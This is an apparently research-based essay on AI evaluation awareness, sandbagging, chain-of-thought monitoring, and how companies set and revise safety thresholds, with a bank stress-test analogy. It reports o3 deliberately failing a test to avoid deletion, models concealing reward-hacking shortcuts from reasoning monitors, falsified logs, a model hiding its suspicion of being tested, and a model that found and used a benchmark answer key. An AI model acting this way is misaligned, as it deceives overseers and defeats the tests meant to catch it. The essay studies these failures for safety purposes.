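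A model can get better at recognising tests while mentioning its suspicions less often. AISI tested four models as research assistants inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%, although it was slightly better at identifying the tests when asked. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

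Studies of models' internal activity suggest that counting only what models write can miss many cases in which they recognise a test. Such a count would have led an evaluator to conclude that the problem was shrinking. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text and found signs that it had recognised a test on about 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of a test involving destructive coding. The same signs appeared in under 1% of real conversations.

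In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared internal signs of test awareness in six open models with what the models wrote. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to find a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the two. This pattern separated real conversations from test questions with a score above 0.7 in every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and a stronger internal signal didn't reliably predict that a model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random pattern did as well or better. One reason may be that the internal signal partly reflects the style of the prompts, since real users and benchmark authors write differently.

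### Does suspicion change a model's conduct?

Recognising a test affects the results of capability tests and conduct tests differently. Passing a capability test shows that a model has the ability, even if it knew it was being tested, unless it cheated. A conduct test examines what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it will lie to its users or disable monitoring. If the model knew it was being watched, good behaviour on a conduct test is weak evidence.

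The best evidence that awareness affects conduct comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested but keep the task the same. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour, and inserting reasoning about being in a test led to less. In the same project, training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

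Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how this could mislead a company. Suppose a model acts covertly in 5% of test cases, and the company accepts anything up to 10%. If other evidence suggests that recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, which is above the company's limit. Running more of the same tests would only measure the 5% more precisely.

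A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. If it thinks it is in a simulation, it may conclude that its actions have no consequences. Nayan and colleagues gave one model 2,587 pairs of requests, identical except that one was real and the other hypothetical. The model flatly refused 16.5% of the real requests and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers, and clear compliance hardly changed.

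A larger experiment in the same study shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of being tested. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the request came with a warning that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the researchers said the situation was real. These similar drops under opposite labels suggest that much of the effect came from having a warning at all. Labelling the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and label showed a statistically significant effect.

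Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is several abilities rather than one. They compared measures of recognition, internal signals and response to framing, and found only one reliable correlation among 15 pairs of measures, a strong link between how well a model recognised tests and how it responded to framing. An evaluator therefore can't take a low score on one measure as proof that a model's test results will carry over to real use.

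Schoen and Nitishinskaya's results on o3 support the same conclusion. In several tests of conduct, the model reasoned increasingly about graders and oversight during training but misbehaved about as often as before, or more. In some cases it may have recognised that it was being tested but misjudged what the test rewarded. For example, a model could correctly infer that it was in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the right answer was to follow every instruction.

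A model's awareness that it is being tested can make the test less useful, even when nobody knows which way it pushes the results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's conduct because the model so often said it was in a test. AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models it studied, but it warns that it might miss a model that sabotages research only when confident it won't be noticed.

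### Sandbagging on capability tests

A model that recognises it is being tested could spoil a dangerous-capability evaluation mainly by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The evaluation would then miss a capability the model has. Sandbagging could also distort a trend, because if an older model held back and its successor didn't, the difference would look like a jump in capability.

In the best-known case, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien reports that o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report results from a similar test, in which the model has no assigned goal but learns that a high score will have a bad consequence, such as losing its abilities. The version of o3 from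 late in its capability training deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%.

When the researchers reversed the incentive, so that a low score would block the model's release, o3's thoughts about the evaluation no longer increased during training. The model's underperformance was "unprompted" only in the sense that nobody told o3 to underperform. The scenario still gave it a reason to, in terms that a real test would be unlikely to use, and the model may sometimes have read the note as a hint about what the testers wanted.

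A sandbagging rate of 10.8% would also do limited damage to a capability test, because one success is enough to show that a model has an ability. If the model decided independently on each attempt, the chance that it would sandbag three times in a row would be about 0.13%. Sandbagging becomes a serious problem if a model does it consistently on the tasks that would trigger an alarm.

Much of the other research begins with models that someone has told or trained to underperform:

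| Study | How the researchers produced the underperformance |
|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) | Told models what level of accuracy to aim for |
| *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) | Told models that showing dangerous knowledge would get them deleted, that they could answer wrongly to avoid this, and which answer was wrong |
| *Propensities Please* (2026) | Gave the model a goal, told it to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests, and labelled harmless questions as such a test |
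| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) | Trained some of five models to do badly under certain conditions, then asked another team to find them |

These experiments are useful for testing detection methods, since the researchers know which models are sandbagging. They also show what a dishonest developer could do. The models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* resemble Volkswagen's cars in that their makers built in the underperformance. But such studies can't show how often a model would sandbag of its own accord. In the experiment with accuracy targets, models with stronger reasoning and better instruction-following sandbagged more readily, as one would expect if the experiment largely measured obedience.

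There appears to be no published case of a leading model sandbagging a dangerous-capability evaluation without an instruction or a warning about high scores. During its capability training, o3 never stated that it was in a test of its conduct when working on hard engineering tasks, even as such statements became common in tests of conduct. That is mildly reassuring, though o3 dates from 2025 and newer models recognise tests better. The absence of known cases is also weak evidence, because successful sandbagging looks the same as a lack of ability unless the model writes down what it is doing, which is how researchers caught o3.

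### How training can hide the evidence

Written reasoning is therefore itself a warning signal, and it can fail for the reason Goodhart gave. AI companies train models partly by rewarding attempts at tasks that score well. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. If developers penalise a model for writing about shortcuts, it can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking them or by no longer mentioning them.

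Suppose that a shortcut always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, and writing about the shortcut incurs a penalty of 0.3. A model that takes the shortcut and writes about it earns 0.7, while one that takes it silently earns 1. The penalty gives the model an incentive to hide the shortcut, but an honest attempt still earns less on average than taking the shortcut either way.

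Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

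Someone who detects shortcuts only by reading the reasoning could have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, those mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while those not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts even though the total had risen.

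Training pressure on the reasoning seems to have caused this, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had stopped the grading from taking the reasoning into account. This is one of the cleaner examples of Goodhart's law in AI. The model's reasoning was a fairly good guide to its shortcuts until training put pressure on what it wrote.

OpenAI researchers found a similar effect in 2025. In *CoT Monitoring*, light pressure on the reasoning made models more capable and better behaved, but with too much pressure they learned to hide their intentions while continuing to hack. The amount of pressure may explain why some accidental grading of the reasoning seems to have done less harm. OpenAI also discovered that some of its graders had been able to see the reasoning of models in training, and it presented evidence that this had not made the models harder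 to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward system and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

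The signal may weaken even without such accidents. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary on OpenAI's documents, chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring works substantially less well on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do more without writing any reasoning and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

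When mentions of testing or sandbagging decline, evaluators have to work out whether the behaviour declined too. Schoen and Nitishinskaya faced this problem with a test of whether o3 would falsify logs. Written thoughts about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of o3's capability training and its release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or was still thinking about the test without writing it down.

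### Does publishing a test make it easier to recognise?

Nobody appears to have measured whether publicising a test makes models more likely to recognise it. There is good reason to suspect that it does, because models learn from public text, which includes descriptions of tests as well as leaked questions and answers. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, the model identified the questions as oddly specific, inferred which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. It could hardly have done so if BrowseComp had been secret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that o3 used the name "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, more often than it used "OpenAI". It had presumably learned the name from published safety research.

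But models can recognise tests they have never read about. AISI built its own sabotage scenarios, and models still judged them more test-like than real coding sessions. On everyday tasks in the same simulated setting, most models did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones. Models recognised the sabotage scenarios by their unusual requests, which secrecy wouldn't have changed. They also get better at recognising tests as they become more capable in general, so we can't tell from the rising scores in *EvalDetectBench* how much publication contributed.

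An experiment could separate the effect of publishing tests from that of general progress in AI models. Researchers could write 200 test tasks to the same plan, publish a random half, and wait for developers to train new models on data that includes the published tasks. If the new models were better than the old ones at recognising both halves as tests, general progress would explain it, and any extra improvement on the published half would be the effect of publication. The researchers would have to keep the other half private for a year or more and repeat the experiment with different kinds of test.

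Published safety policies could affect a model's test scores even if the tests stay secret. O3 deliberately underperformed after reading in a note that high scores would have bad consequences. AI companies publish frameworks under which certain results lead to restrictions or extra safeguards, so a future model might know this without being given a note. Nobody has measured whether that knowledge would affect its score, but researchers could test this by comparing models trained with and without documents about those policies.

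## Who sets the alarm level, and what false alarms do

METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from Anthropic's figures, just short of the company's alarm level of 2. The measurements are far too rough to distinguish the two numbers, but only 2 counts as an alarm. Someone at the company chose 2 rather than 1.5 or 3, and someone decided what would follow from reaching it. Both choices can change without affecting the measurement's accuracy.

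### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was built on if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its account of a later rewrite. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since. The table lists the changes that most affect when a model's ability to do research or act on its own counts as an alarm. Most come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

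| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and adapt on its own triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more testing and faster preparation | At the level first chosen, this ability doesn't require those safeguards |
| October 2024 | Tests specified in advance, with a sixfold safety margin | A reasoned case that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold | Fixed tests go out of date, and nobody can yet calculate a precise margin |
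| February 2026 | Two thresholds, one for automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatic acceleration | One threshold, defined partly as AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Preset levels had proved much more ambiguous than expected |
| April 2026 | The doubling could refer to researchers' productivity | It refers to overall progress in AI capabilities | Readers had found the wording unclear |
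| July 2026 | Unclear whether AI counts if it only offsets a slowdown | It doesn't count | The threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself |

The April change matters because the two readings are far apart. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold improvement in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

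Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. In this example, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to double overall progress. If they worked twice as fast, overall progress would speed up by about 21%. An alarm set at doubled productivity would therefore sound long before one set at doubled progress. Anthropic maintains that it always meant doubled progress, which better fits the original phrase about compressing two years of progress into one.

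The July change concerns a different case. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI's help, but AI assistance keeps it at the usual rate. AI has then made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but this doesn't meet the revised threshold, which requires progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period before AI contributed much. Anthropic argues that a steady trend held up by AI may continue as it is, whereas the threshold is meant for a trend that will accelerate further. The argument is reasonable, but the change removes the alarm in a situation where people may already depend heavily on AI to do the research.

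#### Were the models close to the line?

In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February report, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. The rewrite then removed the entry-level threshold. The policy still serves part of that threshold's purpose, because a separate threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, which is the danger the old threshold required Anthropic to address.

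The July revision took effect on the 8th, a week before METR thinks Anthropic's models may plausibly have met the revised threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not met it.

Four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner traces the change through the company's filings for its planned public share sale. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this judgment uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress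 and what it expected from future models.

The policy allows such an announcement because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the threshold to apply. Counting expectations makes the alarm earlier, since a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. It also makes the alarm harder to check, because the forecasts for future models are among the material that Anthropic had METR redact, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

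#### A softer response

The response to an alarm was changing along with the alarm level. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or already had the stricter safeguards. The 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

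Crossing the automated-research threshold now calls for ambitious security projects, complete records of AI development, systematic checks of the models' behaviour and better internal testing of safeguards. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Even then, the commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. On 2 December it still listed the July version as current.

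The company did announce that it had crossed its line, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it would keep moving the line to avoid such an announcement. But by then the announcement obliged it to do much less than it would have under the 2025 rules, and a count of alarms alone would not show that difference.

### Learning, or moving the line?

Anthropic's explanation is that its original definitions were poorer than it had realized. Its main example is biological weapons, where a threshold that looked precise in 2023 turned out to depend on measurements nobody could make. Its models pass most of the quick tests of relevant knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take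 so long that stronger models arrive before they finish. It calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, though the effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how its competitors react. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that if any leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when crossing one seems not to matter, because otherwise the thresholds are not really commitments.

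If companies revised thresholds only because they had learned more, we would expect some revisions to make alarms more likely and others less likely, and we would not expect revisions to be more common when a model was close to a threshold. Anthropic's early changes partly fit this. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that could greatly advance AI development, and in March 2025 it added one for help with chemical and biological weapons programmes. But in October 2024 it also dropped its requirement for a sixfold safety margin and disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. The February 2026 rewrite removed a threshold at a time when the company was finding it difficult to rule out that its models had reached it.

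Both explanations predict that companies will revise a threshold as a model approaches it. That is usually when people first examine the threshold's exact wording, and also when the company has the most to gain from changing it. Anthropic's published reasons make the learning explanation more credible, but they can't show how much the commercial stakes mattered.

#### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Outsiders have more difficulty judging a change to an alarm level when the company gives no reasons for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an audit of twelve companies' safety policies, compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Version 2.0 set an alarm for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates" and omits both the figure and the years. The company also merged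 two hacking thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one general definition.

The audit found no clear justification for these changes. Google had warned in 2025 that it couldn't rule out some dangerous abilities in its models, but the audit doesn't link the new wording to any particular test result. It also notes that a company may simplify a public document while strengthening its internal practices. Even so, removing the "2x" makes it much harder for an outsider to argue that Google has crossed the threshold.

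OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and let the company release models rated medium or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its rules on political campaigning. Some of its models had already reached medium for persuasion, one level below high, which would have blocked their release. According to the audit, the trial version also had a programme for finding unknown kinds of risk. By the time of the audit, nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for such risks, and the rest scored at most 10%.

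Alarm levels can also change without anyone editing a document. Google DeepMind assesses some abilities relative to "widely available" models, and Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Once a rival releases a model with the same ability, the same test result may no longer count as an alarm, even though the danger to the public hasn't fallen and may have grown with two such models available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends relative standards by arguing that fixed ones could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

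### What an alarm can cost

A company has more reason to care where the alarm level is set if crossing it is expensive. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary scheme giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the resulting system as licensing in practice.

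These events don't show whether a test result prompted the withdrawal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much such results count. Either way, the effect on a company's incentives is the same if it believes that a worrying result could lead to an order like this one.

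The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about a tenth of the time a model spends as its company's best product if that time is six months. If publishing a worrying result raised the chance of such an order by 20 percentage points, the expected loss would be about 2% of that time, plus the business of customers who switch to a rival and don't return. A company could reduce this loss by testing less thoroughly, since it can't report an ability that it hasn't found.

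California's law on advanced AI may also discourage companies from making precise commitments. According to the audit, the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a leading developer, but a company that promises to act at a precise level is easier to catch breaking its promise than one that "may consider" acting "as appropriate". No company in the audit scored as much as 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept.

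Other incentives favour disclosure. If the government tests models before release, a company gains less by withholding a result. Investors can sue over important omissions from a share prospectus, which may help to explain why Anthropic announced its crossing in one. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The June action also didn't stop the leading companies from disclosing results. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. These cases are encouraging, but if a company decided not to report a result, there would be no public record of it.

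### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

Even if the alarm level doesn't change and companies report honestly, people may stop reacting after too many false alarms. The best evidence comes from Simmons and Sutter's study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, which compared casualties with the share of recent warnings in the area that had been false. After controlling for other influences on casualties, such as a tornado's strength, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

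An effect that large would cancel much of the benefit of catching more tornadoes by warning more readily. But Simmons and Sutter compared areas that differed in many ways, and they did not observe whether people ignored sirens. Regions with more false alarms may also have weaker buildings or tornadoes that are harder to see, and statistical adjustments cannot fully account for such differences. A few very deadly tornadoes can also strongly influence such results.

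*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) reports survey evidence that people disagree about what a false alarm is. Some wouldn't count a warning as false if a tornado passed nearby, although the official record would if none touched down in the warned area. A county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict how high its residents thought it was, but people in counties with higher ratios were less likely to take protective action. This is hard to explain as a conscious loss of trust. People may instead copy neighbours who have stopped taking shelter, or the counties may differ in some other way.

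*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015) did find that people's views of how accurate tornado warnings were depended partly on the record where they lived. Those who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would act on a future warning. Missed tornadoes also damaged trust, so raising the alarm level to avoid false alarms risks credibility too.

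A near miss that people understand may do little harm. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. Many had faced an evacuation order for the first storm, which largely spared their area, but this seemed to have little influence on whether they left for the second. Anyone watching the forecast could see that the first storm had been real and had gone elsewhere. Residents also had several days to follow each storm, so the result may not carry over to warnings that give only a few minutes' notice, such as tornado sirens.

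### What would count as a false alarm about AI?

Most AI alarms so far resemble a tornado watch more than a tornado warning. The weather service issues a watch when conditions could produce a tornado, and a warning when it has evidence that one is happening or about to happen. A company that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability in a model is saying that its evidence of safety is too weak. It hasn't claimed that the model has the ability, or predicted that anyone will be harmed.

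In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as a precaution. Suppose a company does this whenever it puts the chance of a dangerous ability at 10% or more, and the chance averages 30% across these cases. If its estimates are accurate, 70% of the precautions will be for models that lack the ability. These shouldn't be called false alarms, just as buying insurance isn't a mistake when the house doesn't burn down. If the burden of the safeguards is a twentieth of the harm they would prevent, a 30% chance is ample reason to have them.

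Precautionary alarms are still open to criticism. If a company said of every new model that it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, the statement would stop distinguishing one model from another. Readers could check the accuracy of the company's estimates only if it published the probabilities and someone later established which models had the ability. Anthropic's laboratory trial shows how hard it is to establish that. By the time the evidence arrives, people have turned to a newer model, so many of these alarms will never be classed as true or false.

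The public can mistake a precaution for a false alarm, and OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is an early example. In February 2019 the company withheld the largest version of this text generator because of concerns about misuse, then released it in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had described misuse as a possibility and released the model in stages to learn more, as a cautious company would whether or not the danger was real. People still cite the episode as a case of crying wolf.

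Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that developers should have to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which they would stop development. A reporting alarm that led to nothing would then be normal, like a tornado watch without a tornado. Anthropic's current policy relies more on a single level. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences might be sensible, but its policy doesn't set any for automated research.

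#### Signs of fatigue

There is little evidence so far that false alarms have made the public or officials less responsive to warnings about AI. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. By February 2026 it concluded that this had mostly not happened, and that governments had moved slowly while giving priority to competitiveness and growth. This doesn't show that false alarms made governments less responsive, because they had not responded strongly to the earlier alarms either. Anthropic also blames its own uncertainty about whether its models were dangerous, which weakened its case for asking others to act. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. If test results contributed to that decision, it is evidence that officials still respond to warnings.

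A company's response to an alarm can weaken without anyone deciding that it should. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. That looks more like an oversight than fatigue, but the risk is similar. The alarm had sounded and the company had announced its response, so outsiders had little reason to keep checking.

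Some careful readers have lost confidence for a different reason. Thezvi still takes the companies' risk documents seriously, but writes that "I no longer take such documents literally, in either direction". He objects that companies will reinterpret their thresholds when it suits them, not that the dangers failed to appear. He is one commentator, and nobody seems to have measured how common this view is. If it spreads, people who hear a company announce that a model has crossed a threshold may first ask whether the company has changed what the threshold means.

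## Ways to keep a watched signal informative

A company can protect its readers' trust in an alarm level by keeping the level fixed. Protecting the measurement is harder because each remedy guards against only some failures. For example, keeping a test secret makes it harder to game but stops outsiders from finding its mistakes.

### Secrecy and the Federal Reserve's stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has argued for years about how much secrecy its bank stress tests need. Each test estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to 10%. The Fed feeds the scenario and each bank's data into 21 models, which project the bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) over nine quarters. Since 2020, the projected fall in capital has helped set how much capital the bank must hold,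 so a better result leaves the bank more money to lend or pay out.

The tests were only ever partly secret, because the Fed published the scenarios, each bank's results and an outline of the method. Before the first test in 2009, many analysts warned that publishing loss estimates for named banks would cause instability, but according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019), publication increased confidence. In 2019 the Fed added some important equations and estimated loss rates for groups of loans. It still withheld the full models because it feared that banks would use the models to improve their results without reducing their risks. Banks might also crowd into the same leniently treated assets, or copy the Fed's models and overlook risks specific to their own business.

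Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 10% in a recession, but the models project 8% for one and 12% for the other. A bank with equal amounts of both gets a projection of 10%, which is correct because the two errors cancel out. If the bank learns the figures and switches entirely to the first kind, its projected loss falls to 8% while its real loss stays at 10%.

The House Financial Services Committee has argued that if disclosure improves banks' results without reducing their risks, the models are at fault. That is true in this example, and public comment could in principle correct both figures. But Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicts a "one-way ratchet", with banks objecting to models that are too harsh and ignoring those that are too lenient. If the Fed corrected only the 12% figure, the balanced bank's projection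 would drop to 9%, which is too low, without any change in the bank's loans.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress-test models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposal. The Fed had announced in December 2024 that it would revise the tests, and banking groups sued that month for more openness. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that outside comments should improve the models, and that disclosure could help banks plan better and investors judge banks' risks more accurately. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also complained that results swung unreasonably from year to year and that there was no meaningful appeals process. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies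 for large banks, calls the concerns about gaming the tests misplaced or significantly overstated.

Barr also objected that yearly rounds of comment would slow improvements to the models, and that the Fed could not take back the details if disclosure proved to be a mistake. In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so it could consider the public's comments first. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had predicted.

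The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone would halve the swings if they were pure noise. But if a bank's risk really jumped, only half the jump would show in the first year.

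It is too early to know whether banks will exploit the published models. In the closest measured case, banks exploit the public formula for systemic importance through window dressing at year-end. A test with 21 models is probably harder to exploit than a score with 13 indicators, but banks also have more to gain from exploiting the test. One commenter on the 2019 rule cited a historical study in which full disclosure made a federal housing regulator's earlier stress test ineffective.

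Barr's own solution, as Orrick (2025) reports it, was to stop using the tests to set binding capital requirements and treat them mainly as a tool for supervisors. With the stakes lowered, banks would gain much less from gaming the tests, and the Fed could change its models freely. But a bad result would no longer automatically raise a bank's capital requirement, so the tests would protect the public only if supervisors were willing to act on the results.

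### Tests that developers haven't seen

AI evaluators can publish their methods and scores while keeping the questions secret. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding organisations outside the leading AI companies to maintain held-out tests under strict access controls. Evaluators can also add new questions every month, or have a program generate them during testing. These measures guard against contamination and make it harder to train a model towards a particular test.

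Nobody appears to have measured how long a held-out test stays free of leaks. Ordinary use can leak a test, because evaluators often send their questions to a developer's own computers, where the developer could keep a copy. A test also stops being useful when it becomes too easy, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did for the best models in 14 months. At that pace, evaluators would need to replace even a perfectly secret test within a year or two.

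Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare. Suppose each month's test has 100 new questions, and a model answers about half of them correctly. Each score then has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two models tested in different months has a standard error of about 7. A ten-point rise could well be luck, or the new questions could be easier. Evaluators can deal with differences in difficulty by running older models on the new questions too. AISI did this on its Zero Energy range, where GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed that the range was not simply easy. This takes extra computing power, and the older models have to remain available.

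Keeping a test private does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. For the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of tests, including two tests that OpenAI had kept private, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

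### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues avoid most of those signs by testing the new model on real conversations. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, delete everything after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving the user about which tools the new model used. The share of replies with a given problem is their forecast of how often it will occur after release. After release, they run the same checks on the new model's conversations with users and compare the results with the forecast.

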